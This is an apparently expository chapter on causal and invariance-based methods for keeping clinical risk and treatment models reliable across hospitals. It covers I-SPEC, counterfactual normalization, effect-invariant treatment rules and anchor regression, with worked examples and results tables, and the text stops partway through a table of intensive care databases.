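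This protection makes the prediction less accurate at Hospital 1 for a patient with pain who takes aspirin. The correct risk there is 62%, but the stable prediction is 50%. The protection also covers only the changes the modeler declares. If cancer is more common at a new hospital, the factor P(cancer) is wrong there. The modeler can declare cancer mutable too, but that leaves only P(pain | cancer, aspirin). The model then gives anyone with chest pain a risk of 80%, as though half of all patients had cancer, until someone supplies the local prevalence.

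Unobserved confounders can also make P(Y | do(M), Z) impossible to compute from the records. The method then tries other choices of Z but may not find one that works.

When the graph is a guess, a method that relies on it can predict better or worse than the alternatives. Subbaswamy and colleagues tested their method by predicting hourly bike rentals from the weather in a season left out of the training data. Of the four methods they compared, theirs had the lowest error in three of eight tests and the highest in two.

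### Unstable paths and corrected measurements

Declaring an entire mechanism mutable can be too coarse. In *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) instead mark individual edges of the causal graph. An edge is unstable if its effect may change between environments, and a path is unstable if it contains at least one unstable edge. A prediction is stable if the outcome's mechanism is stable and no unstable path carries information from the inputs to the outcome.

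Using a variable as a model input can create an association between two other variables that both influence it. For example, if smoking and a hospital's prescribing policy both affect whether a patient takes aspirin, then among patients with the same aspirin use, the policy helps predict who smokes.

There are three ways to block unstable paths:

- Choosing which features to use often blocks stable paths as well.
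- Intervening with do(M) removes all the arrows into each variable in M, including stable ones.
- Computing a counterfactual, such as the blood pressure a patient would have had without treatment, can remove one arrow and leave the rest.

Counterfactual methods need the strongest assumptions. *Counterfactual Normalization* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2018) considers a model that detects meningitis partly from low blood pressure. Beta blockers also lower blood pressure, and hospitals differ in who receives them. The method estimates the drug's effect and removes it from the reading. If beta blockers lower blood pressure by 15 points, a treated patient's reading of 100 is corrected to 115. The model uses the corrected reading but not the prescription. This requires the effects on blood pressure to be additive, so that the drug lowers it by the same amount in patients with and without meningitis.

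They tested the method on records of 27,633 patients at one hospital, 388 of whom had sepsis with a blood-clotting disorder. The model used age, chronic conditions, and a clotting measurement minus the estimated effects of five types of treatment. To create an artifact, they removed about 90% of the treated patients without sepsis from the training data, which made treatment look like a strong sign of sepsis.

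| | AUC, biased data | AUC, original population | Precision-recall area, biased data | Precision-recall area, original population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Corrected model | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The area under the precision-recall curve is the more revealing measure here because few patients had sepsis and it is sensitive to false alarms. The corrected model did worse on data with the artifact and better on data without it. But the researchers created the artifact themselves, and a clinical expert helped them draw the graph.

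### I-SPEC

Drawing a complete causal graph for dozens of clinical variables is rarely practical. I-SPEC, the method that Subbaswamy and Saria (2020), in *I-SPEC*, propose, learns as much of the graph as the data allow and leaves the declaration to the modeler. It has three steps:

1. **Learn a partial graph.** The analyst pools the records from all the training hospitals and adds the hospital as a variable. An algorithm then tests which variables are independent of each other given the rest, under the rule that nothing in the records can cause the hospital. The result is a partial ancestral graph, which represents all the causal graphs that fit these tests. An ordinary arrow means that one variable causes the other, possibly through others. A double-headed arrow means that neither causes the other and they share an unobserved confounder. A circle at the end of an edge means that the data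 do not settle what belongs there.
2. **Declare the mutable variables.** Any variable that the hospital may directly influence, according to the graph, is a candidate. The modeler can declare all the candidates mutable or only some of them.
3. **Search for a stable prediction.** For each set Z of other features, the method checks whether the data determine P(Y | do(M), Z) uniquely in every graph that the partial graph represents. Of the predictions that pass, it returns the one with the lowest error on held-out training data.

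If the partial graph is correct, the result is stable under any change in the declared mechanisms, however large. Subbaswamy and Saria contrast this with methods that look only for relations that match across datasets. In their view, those methods give developers no guarantee about the specific changes a model can withstand.

The first step assumes that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph, not from effects that cancel out. The earlier pneumonia example violates this assumption because the effects of sicker patients and better intensive care canceled out.

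### Predicting death at three hospitals

Subbaswamy and Saria applied I-SPEC to 24,787 intensive care patients at three hospitals in one network. Hospital 1 had 16,608 patients, Hospital 2 had 5,621 and Hospital 3 had 2,558. In-hospital mortality was 7%, 10% and 12%, respectively. The models predicted death from 17 features from the first 24 hours, including age, type of admission, chronic diseases and the worst values of 12 physiological measurements.

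The researchers then added a simulated feature that recorded whether laboratory tests took place in the morning or at night, an extreme version of the timing effects that Agniel and colleagues found. At Hospital 1, 65% of patients who died had morning tests, compared with 40% of survivors. At Hospital 2 the figure was 50% for both groups, and at Hospital 3 it was 40% for those who died and 65% for survivors. A model trained on this feature alone at Hospital 1 would have an AUC of 0.625 there, 0.5 at Hospital 2 and 0.375 at Hospital 3.

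In the learned graph, the hospital possibly influenced 12 variables, including age, bicarbonate (a blood measurement of acid balance), admission type and lab timing. The researchers compared three logistic regressions. The first ignored the shifts and used every feature. The second guarded against shifts in all 12 variables, roughly as a method without a declaration would. The third, the I-SPEC model, guarded against shifts in only admission type and lab timing.

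They trained each model at Hospital 1 and tested it on held-out patients from all three hospitals, over 100 random splits. They also trained versions at Hospitals 2 and 3 and checked whether models from different hospitals ranked the same patients in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means identical orderings. The table gives medians.

| Shifts the model guards against | Features used | AUC, Hospital 1 | AUC, Hospital 2 | AUC, Hospital 3 | Rank correlation |
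|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| All 12 variables | 7 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Admission type and lab timing | 13 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The model that guarded against every shift performed worse at all three hospitals than the model that ignored shifts, even at Hospital 3, where the timing effect was reversed. Its rankings were the most consistent, but it had lost too much useful information. The I-SPEC model performed much better. Compared with the model that ignored shifts, it gained only 0.01 at Hospital 2 and 0.02 at Hospital 3, and lost 0.05 at Hospital 1. Its advantage in consistency was clearer in the worst runs, where the rank correlation of the model that ignored shifts fell as low as 0.34.

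### Should the model respond to bicarbonate?

The I-SPEC model did so much better than the cautious one because it was not required to be stable to shifts in physiological measurements. Subbaswamy and Saria argue that changes in administrative policy should not affect a patient's predicted risk, but changes in physiology may be clinically meaningful. They think a prediction should reflect, for example, the differences in bicarbonate levels that arise when hospitals treat patients differently.

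This is an attempt to keep policy effects and discard artifacts, but letting a prediction respond to a difference doesn't ensure that it responds correctly. The model learned the relation between low bicarbonate and death at Hospital 1. In the learned graph, bicarbonate does not cause death, but the two share unobserved common causes, such as an acute kidney condition. If the hospital influences bicarbonate, using bicarbonate as an input opens an unstable path from the hospital through bicarbonate and the kidney condition to death. By the researchers' criterion, the relation is then not guaranteed to hold at other hospitals.

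An invented example shows what can go wrong. At each of two hospitals, 20% of patients have a kidney condition. At Hospital 1, 40% of patients with the condition die, compared with 5% of those without it. Bicarbonate is low in 80% of patients with the condition and 10% of those without it. Hospital 2 gives bicarbonate infusions, so only 40% of its patients with the condition have a low reading. The infusions may only correct the reading, or they may be part of better care that also halves deaths from the condition.

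| Patients at Hospital 2 | Prediction of a model from Hospital 1 | Actual mortality if only the reading changes | Actual mortality if care also halves deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low bicarbonate | 28% | 22.5% | 12.5% |
| Normal bicarbonate | 7% | 10% | 7% |
| All patients | 10% | 12% | 8% |

Overall mortality at Hospital 1 is 12%. The model therefore predicts the same improvement at Hospital 2 whether or not there is one, because the features look the same in both cases. The predicted improvement is an artifact if the infusions only change the reading, and an underestimate if care really is better.

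The mortality experiment cannot rule out this kind of error. AUC and rank correlation depend only on how patients are ranked, and in the invented example low bicarbonate goes with higher mortality in every column. Comparing predicted and actual death rates at Hospitals 2 and 3 would be more informative, but the paper does not report this comparison.

The last column also violates the declaration's assumptions. If better care lowers mortality among patients with the same kidney condition, the mechanism for death has changed. Subbaswamy and Saria did not declare mortality mutable, and if they had, no set of features would have given a stable prediction.

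Recording the treatment would help, as the intensive care column did in the earlier example. Subbaswamy and colleagues make the same point about the asthma case.

Another option is to collect some data at the new hospital. Pearl and Bareinboim show that when the graph limits the change to one mechanism, measuring a few variables again can be enough, sometimes without collecting any new outcomes.

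### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that the graph may be wrong, as one arrow was in the experiment. The researchers generated lab timing from the hospital and whether the patient died, so the true arrow runs from death to lab timing. The learned graph instead has a double-headed arrow between the two, which means an unobserved confounder. This mistake was harmless because leaving out lab timing is right in both cases.

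The guarantee of stability holds only if the graph is right, and other parts of the graph are harder to believe. Age is the only recorded variable shown as a cause of death, and the other nine variables with an edge to death have double-headed arrows. Taken literally, this means that metastatic cancer can contribute to deaths in hospital only by changing the patient's age.

One reply is that a partial graph at least shows some of its uncertainty, and that clinicians can inspect it and object, which they cannot do with a representation inside a neural network. Researchers are also trying to reduce the need for a graph. For example, *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) proposes a Bayesian method for finding suitable adjustment variables without one, though for treatment effects rather than predictions.

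A second objection is that the declaration is a matter of judgment. Two clinicians could reasonably disagree about whether admission type reflects administrative habits or how ill the patients are. But the data often can't settle such questions, so any method must make an assumption about them. I-SPEC makes the assumption visible, and a modeler can try several declarations and see how much the predictions change. Good performance at one new hospital would not show that the declaration was correct, because a model built on a wrong declaration can still perform well if the relevant mechanisms there happen to match those at the training hospitals.

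The experiment is also weak evidence about real hospitals, because the researchers simulated the most damaging shift. They report no comparison without lab timing, so the results don't show whether I-SPEC would have helped with the real differences between these hospitals. They also learned the graph from all three hospitals, including the two they treated as new, although they fit the coefficients of the models in the AUC comparison only on data from Hospital 1.

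Both stable models also left out lab timing and admission type, so the experiment mainly tests a careful choice of features. The case for do(M) retaining more information rests on the theory and on separate simulations, where a model of this kind had lower error than the best stable set of features. But an ordinary model was more accurate than both when the new environment resembled the training data.

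The simulation was useful because it gave the researchers a shift whose cause they knew, which real records rarely provide. It shows that declaring which differences to keep can remove one known artifact without removing most of the physiology.

A harder problem is that the modeler declares whole variables mutable, but a single variable can differ between hospitals because of both policy effects and artifacts. Bicarbonate, for example, may differ because of a treatment, a new blood analyzer, or both. The modeler can only guard against both differences by declaring bicarbonate mutable, or leave the model exposed to both. Separating them requires a graph with one node for the patient's true bicarbonate and another for the reading, with the analyzer affecting only the reading. The hospitals could then measure the analyzers' effect by sending the same blood samples to both laboratories, much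 as the brain-imaging studies sent the same people to every scanner.

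## What should stay constant when the prediction guides treatment?

Invariance methods look for features that give the same risk at every hospital, but a treatment decision often requires less. To decide whether a patient should go to intensive care, a doctor needs to know how much intensive care would lower the patient's risk. That reduction can be the same at two hospitals even when the risk is not.

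### Three quantities

In the earlier invented example, hospitals A and B send different shares of their severe pneumonia patients to intensive care. We now add Hospital C, where the risk of death is 6 percentage points higher than at A and B, both on the ward and in intensive care, for a reason the records omit. We assume for now that chance decides which severe patients get an intensive care bed.

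| Severe pneumonia patients | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in intensive care | 90% | 20% | 50% |
| Risk under current care | 12% | 26% | 26% |
| Risk if untreated (on the ward) | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| Risk if treated (in intensive care) | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Change in risk from treatment | −20 points | −20 points | −20 points |

The risk under current care is an average over the treatments a hospital gives. At A, it is (0.9 × 10%) + (0.1 × 30%) = 12%. An ordinary model without a column for intensive care estimates this risk, which is the right one for forecasting how many patients will die. The risk if untreated, which the asthma model did not estimate, matters for deciding who can safely go without intensive care. The change in risk matters for deciding who should get the last free bed.

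Severe patients at A appear to face less than half the risk of those at B, although an untreated patient faces the same risk at both. Risk under current care is the same at B and C, but an untreated patient faces a higher risk at C. Only the change in risk is the same at all three hospitals.

The risk without treatment is also a poor substitute for the change in risk from treatment. A patient whose risk would be 60% on the ward and 58% in intensive care has twice the risk on the ward of A's severe patients, but would benefit only a tenth as much from intensive care.

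### Risk under a stated course of treatment

Caruana and colleagues proposed repairing the asthma score by hand. Schulam and Saria (2017), in *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, argue that the underlying problem is what the model learns to predict. They write Y[a] for a patient's outcome under treatment a, and Y[∅] for the outcome with no treatment. A model for deciding whom to treat should estimate P(Y[∅] | X), not P(Y | X).

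The records show each patient's outcome under only one course of treatment, so this takes two assumptions:

- **Consistency.** If a patient received treatment a, the recorded outcome is Y[a].
- **No unobserved confounders.** Among patients with the same recorded features, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would fare under each option.

Then P(Y[a] | X) = P(Y | A = a, X), where A is the treatment the patient received. We can estimate the right-hand side from ordinary records if some patients with features X received treatment a. In the pneumonia example, this means calculating separate death rates for patients treated on the ward and in intensive care.

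Real patients receive several treatments at irregular times, and each new measurement can affect the next treatment. Schulam and Saria therefore jointly model when events happen, which treatment is chosen and how the outcome changes over time. For the outcome, they use a Gaussian process, a probability model for curves. After training, a user can specify future treatments, or no treatment, and the model predicts how the patient's measurements would change.

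This version assumes that the timing and choice of treatments depend only on the recorded history, not on unrecorded signs of how the patient will fare. It also assumes that the decision to take a measurement reveals nothing about its value beyond what the history already shows. The blood tests at 4 am are a reason to doubt this second assumption. Schulam and Saria acknowledge that statistical tests cannot check either assumption.

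They tested the idea on simulated patients. Each had a health marker that clinicians followed for 24 hours, with high values meaning good health. Without treatment, the marker kept declining, declined and then leveled off, or stayed stable. Treatment raised it by a fixed amount for two hours. At hour 12, the models had to predict its value at hour 24. The ordinary model averaged over the treatments that usually followed, while the counterfactual model predicted the value without further treatment.

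The researchers trained both models under three rules for choosing treatments, then applied every version to the same test patients. Only rule 3 violated the assumptions. The risk scores ran from 0 to 1. The rank correlations compare each version of a model with the version trained under rule 1. AUC measures how well the scores identify patients whose marker would fall below zero without treatment.

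| | Ordinary model | Counterfactual model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, trained under rule 1 | 0.853 | 0.872 |
| AUC, trained under rule 2 | 0.832 | 0.872 |
| AUC, trained under rule 3 | 0.806 | 0.829 |
| Average change in risk score, rule 2 instead of rule 1 | 0.083 | 0.001 |
| Average change in risk score, rule 3 instead of rule 1 | 0.162 | 0.128 |
| Rank correlation, rules 1 and 2 | 0.857 | 0.998 |
| Rank correlation, rules 1 and 3 | 0.640 | 0.562 |

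A rank correlation of 0.857 means that the two versions of the ordinary model put about 7% of patient pairs in opposite orders, even though the patients and the effect of treatment were the same. The two versions of the counterfactual model did so for about 0.1% of pairs. Under rule 3, the counterfactual model's rankings were less consistent than the ordinary model's, although its AUC was still higher. With real records, nobody can be sure whether the doctors' choices resemble rule 2 or rule 3.

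The simulation changed only how doctors chose treatments, which is how hospitals A and B differ. It did not include a hospital like C, where untreated patients do worse for an unrecorded reason. A model that correctly learned the 30% untreated risk from A and B would still underestimate that risk at C.

Schulam and Saria also trained their model on intensive care records of 428 patients with signs of kidney failure, to predict creatinine, a waste product that dialysis removes. Its average error over the next 24 hours was 0.39, and a version that ignored treatment had an error 0.07 higher. But this comparison covers only the treatments that patients received. The researchers say they could not measure the accuracy of the predictions for other treatments without an experiment.

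### Treatment rules that work at a new hospital

A method can learn a rule for choosing the treatment, instead of predicting risk and leaving the decision to a doctor. Researchers call such a rule a policy, but "treatment rule" avoids confusion with hospital policies. In *Invariant Policy Learning*, Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) study when a rule learned in several environments will work in a new one.

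In a simplified version of their example, an unrecorded genetic factor U determines which of two drugs suits a patient. The patient's health score is U plus noise with drug 1 and −U plus noise with drug 2. A laboratory marker equals U plus noise at the training hospital but −U plus noise at a new one. U and the marker's noise are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. At the training hospital, the best rule based on the marker gives drug 1 to patients with positive values and drug 2 to the rest. Compared with choosing the drug by coin toss, this rule raises the average score by 0.56 at the training hospital and lowers it by 0.56 at the new one.

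Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore look for a set of features S that is invariant, which means that if treatment depends only on the features in S, the distribution of the outcome given those features must be the same in every environment. In the example, any set that contains the marker does not meet this condition.

This is hard to test on existing records because doctors may have chosen treatments using features outside S. The method therefore resamples the records to imitate a treatment rule that uses only S. Each patient's weight is the probability, under the imitated rule, of the treatment they received, divided by its probability under the rule the doctors followed. As in ICP, the method then checks whether the average prediction error differs between environments.

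In the pneumonia example, a test of the severity category might imitate a rule that sends half of all severe patients to intensive care. At A, intensive care patients then get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and ward patients a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Mortality was originally 12% at A and 26% at B, but it is 20% at both in the resampled data, so severity passes. Resampled mortality at C is 26%, so severity fails once C is included.

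If a set passes and remains invariant at the new hospital, the best rule based on it does at least as well there as giving everyone the same treatment. The researchers also prove that none of this is necessary if the recorded features explain all the differences in outcome between environments, because pooling the data and using every feature is then already optimal.

They tried the method on data from 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies widely from person to person. The patients came from 21 research groups on four continents. They sorted the groups into four environments by the racial composition of their patients, as a rough substitute for continent. The data include each patient's best dose, so they could score any recommendation of a low, medium or high dose. They trained on three environments and tested on the fourth.

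On the original data, the invariant rules did about as well as ordinary ones. The researchers then removed two genetic features and added an artificial feature whose relation to them changed between environments. With this change, the invariant rules did better than the ordinary ones in most of the four test environments. But in one, the method failed to exclude the artificial feature, possibly because the feature's relation to the outcome didn't change enough across the other three.

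### Effect-invariant sets

Hospital C fails the invariance test because of a difference that has no bearing on who should go to intensive care. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* proposes a weaker condition that C can satisfy. A set of patient features is effect-invariant if the effect of treatment given those features is the same in every environment, even if the baseline risk varies. This is equivalent to splitting the expected outcome into two terms:

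E_e[Y | X_S = x, do(T = t)] = ψ(x, t) + ν(x, e)

Here t is the treatment, and ψ is the effect of t compared with a baseline treatment, for which ψ is zero. The effect ψ is the same at every hospital. The main effect ν can vary by hospital but doesn't depend on the treatment, so it cancels when a doctor compares treatments. For severe pneumonia, ν is 30% at A and B and 36% at C, while ψ is 0 on the ward and −20 points in intensive care.

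This partly avoids the problem that two explanations can fit the same death rates. The 6 extra points at C could come from worse nursing, sicker patients or a difference in how staff record deaths. The modeler doesn't need to know which, as long as the increase is the same with and without intensive care.

That condition can easily fail. If C's records missed a quarter of all deaths, the recorded risks would be 27% and 12%, and the apparent effect would shrink from 20 points to 15. The effect could also be constant in relative rather than absolute terms. If intensive care cut the risk to a third at every hospital, C's risk would fall from 36% to 12%, or by 24 points instead of 20. When untreated risks differ, a treatment that has any effect can't have both the same absolute effect and the same relative effect everywhere. A constant 20-point reduction is also impossible at a hospital where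 the untreated risk is only 15%. The paper notes that other measures of effect lead to other ways of splitting the outcome, so for mortality the choice of scale is a substantive assumption.

The paper gives two tests for effect invariance. The simpler one fits a regression with a main effect for each hospital, a shared treatment effect, and an extra treatment effect for each hospital. It then uses a Wald test to check whether the extra effects are all zero. Centering and weighting the treatment variable keeps the test valid in large samples even if the main effect has the wrong form.

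The other test allows curved treatment effects. For a patient with features x, treatment t (1 or 0) and outcome y, it calculates

O = μ(x, 1) − μ(x, 0) + t·(y − μ(x, 1))/π(x) − (1 − t)·(y − μ(x, 0))/(1 − π(x))

where μ is the predicted outcome at that patient's hospital and π(x) is the probability of treatment. The average of O given the features equals the treatment effect if either μ or π is correct. The test then asks whether that average depends on the hospital. In simulations with 1,000 to 8,000 observations, this test wrongly rejected the effect-invariant set about 5% of the time, as intended. The Wald test rejected it too often when the treatment effect was curved, but was better at detecting sets that were not effect-invariant when everything was linear.

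The paper's real data come from HeartSteps, a 42-day trial of a phone app that suggested short walks. The app decided at random, up to five times a day, whether to send a suggestion. The researchers treated 27 users as separate environments, with an average of 160 decisions each. The outcome was the logarithm of the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. The rule could use the time of day, the user's location, how much the user's step count usually varied at that time, and how often the user opened the app.

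No set of features passed the test for full invariance at the 5% level, but five passed the test for effect invariance. Time of day alone had a p-value of 0.61, while two other sets passed only narrowly, with p-values of 0.08 and 0.09. Every set that included app use failed the effect invariance test, so the effect of a suggestion at a given level of app use probably differed between users.

The researchers then left out one user at a time and learned a rule from the others. They could not try the rule on the left-out user, so they fitted a regression to that user's data and simulated 1,000 decisions from it. For 17 of the 27 users, the effect-invariant rule did better than a rule based on all four features (p = 0.008), but its average advantage was slight. This is encouraging but limited evidence for hospitals, because the app chose at random with known probabilities, which doctors rarely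 do.

The paper acknowledges that restricting a rule to effect-invariant features can also make decisions worse. The restriction discards any feature whose relation to the treatment effect changes between hospitals, even if the change is slight and the feature is useful at all of them. The proof that the effect-invariant rule has the best worst-case performance assumes that in some possible environment the discarded features don't help at all.

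### Choosing what to adjust for

To estimate a treatment effect from records, researchers normally compare patients who are alike on features that influence both treatment and outcome. Adjusting for everything in the records can introduce bias. Suppose a randomly assigned treatment adds 5 to an outcome Y, which also has noise of variance 1, and a later complication score equals Y plus independent noise of variance 1. A regression of Y on treatment alone gives the correct effect of 5. If the analyst adds the complication score, the estimate falls to 2.5, because the score already contains part of the benefit.

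Such variables are called bad controls. Shi, Veitch and Blei (2020), in *Invariant Representation Learning for Treatment Effect Estimation*, use differences between hospitals to exclude them. In their example, a study uses records from hospitals around the world to estimate whether sleeping pills affect lung disease. A condition that results from lung disease would be a bad control. But with thousands of variables, experts may not be able to draw a graph that identifies every bad control. Using only variables from before treatment helps, but some of these may almost perfectly predict who gets the treatment, which leaves few treated and untreated patients who are comparable.

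Their method has three steps:

1. Train a model Q(T, X) with IRMv1 to predict the outcome from treatment and all the other features, using the hospitals as environments.
2. For each treated patient, predict the outcome with treatment and without it, leaving the other features unchanged.
3. Average the differences at each hospital.

With enough different hospitals, IRM should drop the bad controls and leave only the direct causes of the outcome, which are safe to adjust for. This assumes that the records include all the direct causes and no steps through which the treatment works. If the records contain such steps, the method estimates only the part of the effect that bypasses them.

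In one set of simulations, Shi and colleagues used real features from a speed-dating study but simulated the treatment and a yes-or-no outcome. They added 20 copies of a bad control, a variable influenced by both the treatment and the outcome. Depending on the setup, adjusting for every variable gave average errors of 0.26 to 0.46 in the estimated effect, compared with 0.03 to 0.16 for their method. Without bad controls, both approaches had errors below 0.1. In separate linear simulations, ICP removed most of the bad controls but also discarded features the analysis needed, so its estimates were worse.

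The speed-dating simulation is an extreme case because in one of the three environments the bad control was almost exactly the sum of treatment and outcome. The benefit also depended on how the environments differed. When the researchers mixed data from three environments to make them more alike, the method became less able to exclude the bad control.

Because the method relies on IRM, it also rules out unexplained differences in baseline risk like the one at Hospital C. Effect-invariant sets allow these differences. So if timestamps are enough to exclude the bad controls, a doctor who only needs to compare treatments at hospitals like C is better off with a method that allows separate main effects.

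### When the records can't show the effect

None of the four papers checks a treatment effect estimated from several hospitals' records against a randomized trial at a new hospital. Such a check would be valuable because testing for agreement between hospitals can't detect some of the most likely errors.

The most familiar problem is unrecorded severity. Suppose half the patients with a given severity score look especially ill in a way that the records omit. Without treatment, 40% of these patients and 20% of the others die, and treatment lowers both risks by 10 percentage points. Doctors treat 80% of the patients who look especially ill and 20% of the others. Mortality is then 26% among treated patients and 24% among untreated ones, so the treatment appears slightly harmful even though it saves one patient in ten.

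If doctors at every hospital choose patients this way, the apparent effect is +2 points everywhere, and the severity score passes the test for effect invariance. If one hospital instead assigns treatment at random, its estimate is the correct −10 points, and the score fails the test even though the true effect is the same everywhere. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* rules out both cases by assuming that treatment depends only on recorded features. Even under this assumption, an unrecorded trait that changes how well the treatment works can make the effect differ between hospitals if the trait is more common at some of them.

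Records are also uninformative when a hospital treats nearly everyone or no one. If A had 1,000 severe patients and sent 99% to intensive care, its estimate of the untreated risk would depend on ten people and have a standard error of about 14 points. If A treated everyone and C treated no one, treatment would coincide with hospital, just as diagnosis did in the earlier scanner example. The 26-point gap in mortality would combine the 20-point treatment effect with the 6-point difference between the hospitals. Analysts can compare only the kinds of patients whom the same hospital sometimes treats and sometimes doesn't, but the result then applies only to those patients.

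Finally, two hospitals may use the same name for different treatments. "Intensive care" might mean one nurse per patient at one hospital and little more than a heart monitor at another. If the first lowers the risk by 20 percentage points and the second by 8, a pooled estimate from equally informative data is 14 points, which is wrong for both. Treating them as one treatment violates the consistency assumption, because Y[a] has no single meaning when a covers both. A test may show that the effects differ, but not whether the cause is the content of the treatment, the patients or the way doctors choose which patients receive it. Recording the components of each treatment separately would at least let researchers compare patients who received the same care.

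## Can site differences be damped instead of removed?

Invariance methods aim to drop any relation that changes between hospitals. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) introduced a milder alternative for linear models. Anchor regression penalizes a model when its predictions at a hospital are too high or too low on average, and the analyst chooses how strong the penalty is.

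### A penalty on each hospital's average error

An anchor is a recorded variable that accounts for differences in the data and that no other variable in the model influences. Here the anchor is the hospital. A patient's residual r_i is the actual outcome minus the predicted one. If hospital e has n_e patients and an average residual of r̄_e, its squared errors split into two parts:

Σ r_i² = Σ (r_i − r̄_e)² + n_e · r̄_e²

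The first part measures how much the residuals vary among patients at the same hospital. The second is positive whenever predictions there are too high or too low on average. Ordinary least squares gives both parts the same weight. Anchor regression multiplies the second by the anchor strength γ, which gives

minimize over β: Σ_e [ Σ_{i in e} (y_i − x_iβ)² + (γ − 1) · n_e · r̄_e² ]

Suppose two hospitals have 100 patients each, with average residuals of +0.5 and −0.5. Each hospital adds 100 × 0.25 × (γ − 1) to the penalty, for a total of 50(γ − 1). The penalty is zero at γ = 1, where the method is least squares, and 200 at γ = 5. At γ = 0 the hospital averages drop out of the loss, and the fit depends only on comparisons between patients at the same hospital. A very large γ forces every hospital's average residual as close to zero as the features allow.

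Unlike V-REx, anchor regression adds no penalty for a hospital whose patients are harder to predict, as long as the model's average prediction there matches the average outcome.

### Fluid and swelling at two hospitals

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the method with an example that is easy to set in a hospital. Let X be the amount of fluid a patient receives, Y the swelling that follows, and H the severity of the illness, which nobody records. All three are deviations from an average:

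- H is random with variance 1.
- X = A + H + noise of variance 1.
- Y = X + 2H + noise of variance 1.

A is +1 at a hospital that gives fluid generously and −1 at one that restricts it. Each unit of fluid adds one unit of swelling. But within either hospital, patients who received one more unit of fluid have two more units of swelling on average, because sicker patients get more fluid and would have swelled more anyway.

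Comparing the hospitals' averages removes this bias because average severity is the same at both. Average fluid and average swelling each differ by 2 units, so the effect is 1 unit of swelling per unit of fluid. This method is instrumental variables regression, which estimates a feature's effect using a variable, called the instrument, that influences the outcome only through that feature. The hospital is a valid instrument here because it changes only how much fluid patients receive.

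The anchor regression coefficient on fluid is (4 + γ)/(2 + γ), which falls from 2 toward 1 as γ grows. The table gives the mean squared error at new hospitals whose fluid policy differs from the average by 0, 1, 3 or 5 units, compared with 1 unit for the training hospitals.

| Anchor strength γ | Coefficient on fluid | Error, shift of 0 | Error, shift of 1 | Error, shift of 3 | Error, shift of 5 |
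|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 28.0 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 7.2 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Very large | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Predicting with the true effect of fluid gives the same error at every hospital, but a larger error than least squares at hospitals like those in the training data. The model with γ = 5 still relies partly on the link between fluid and unrecorded severity. It predicts better than the true effect until the shift exceeds about 3.5 units.

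### The worst case that the penalty covers

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the penalized error per patient equals the worst mean squared error over a set of possible new hospitals. These hospitals differ from the average in the same directions as the training hospitals, by up to √γ times as much. At γ = 5 in the fluid example, the set includes shifts of up to about 2.2 units. The penalized fit has a worst error of 4.4 over this set, compared with 5.4 for least squares and 5.0 for the true effect.

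The proof assumes that all relations are linear and that hospitals differ only by adding constants to variables. Under these assumptions, a protocol could lower every patient's organ-failure score by one point but couldn't help only severe patients, because that would change how strongly severity affects the outcome. The original proof also required the noise to be independent of the hospital. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) shows that the noise level can vary between hospitals, but the guaranteed error then reflects the average noise in the training data, not the noise at a particular new hospital.

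In return for these restrictions, the theorem allows hospitals to directly affect the outcome or to affect an unobserved confounder, which the theory behind ICP and IRM rules out. In those cases, the method no longer recovers causal effects, even when γ is very large. This can help prediction. In another example by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the new environment shifts an unobserved confounder, and the true causal coefficient predicts worse than least squares whatever the size of the shift.

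Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, find a similar result with a related estimator. In their simulation, one feature causes the outcome with a coefficient of 1, and the other is a consequence of the outcome. The second environment shifts both features and the outcome. As the penalty grows, the coefficients approach 0.44 on the cause and −0.92 on the consequence, so the most stable prediction relies mainly on a feature that has no effect on the outcome.

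The guarantee gives little protection against differences that are weak or rare in the training data. In a simulation in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026), the anchor only slightly shifted a feature caused by the outcome. Anchor regression therefore barely penalized the use of that feature, and its coefficients stayed far from the causal ones.

In Londschien's example of a rare shift, 90% of the data come from environments with a shift of size 1 in one feature, and 10% from environments with a shift of size 3 in another. Because the penalty averages over all environments, covering the rare shift requires a γ of at least 10, which protects more than needed against the common one. He proposes averaging the penalty over only the worst-predicted share of the data, such as 10%, so that γ = 1 is enough. But small hospitals can look badly predicted by chance. With 25 patients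 and a residual variance of 1, the squared mean residual averages 0.04 even if the true mean residual is zero. So far, he has tried this version on New York taxi fares, not hospital data.

### Nine intensive care databases

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2026) is the largest hospital test of anchor regression. It combines nine intensive care databases, with about 400,000 patients and 10 million observations in total. The last column below shows how often circulatory failure followed within eight hours, among the observations used to predict it.

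| Database | Source | Patients | Circulatory failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | 207 US hospitals | 188,257 | 17.8% |
| MIMIC-IV | Boston, 2008–2022 | 65,204 | 13.2% |
| HiRID | Switzerland | 33,586 | 5.2% |
| MIMIC-III (part) | Boston, 2001–2008 | 27,337 | 13.4% |
| SICdb | Salzburg | 21,403 | 3.9% |
| AUMCdb | Amsterdam | 19,993 | 9.3% |
| NWICU | 12 hospitals around Chicago | 22,969 | 15.1% |
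| PICdb | Children's hospital in Zhejiang, China | 12,565 | 1.2% |
| Zigong | Patients with suspected infection, China | 2,583 | 4.6% |

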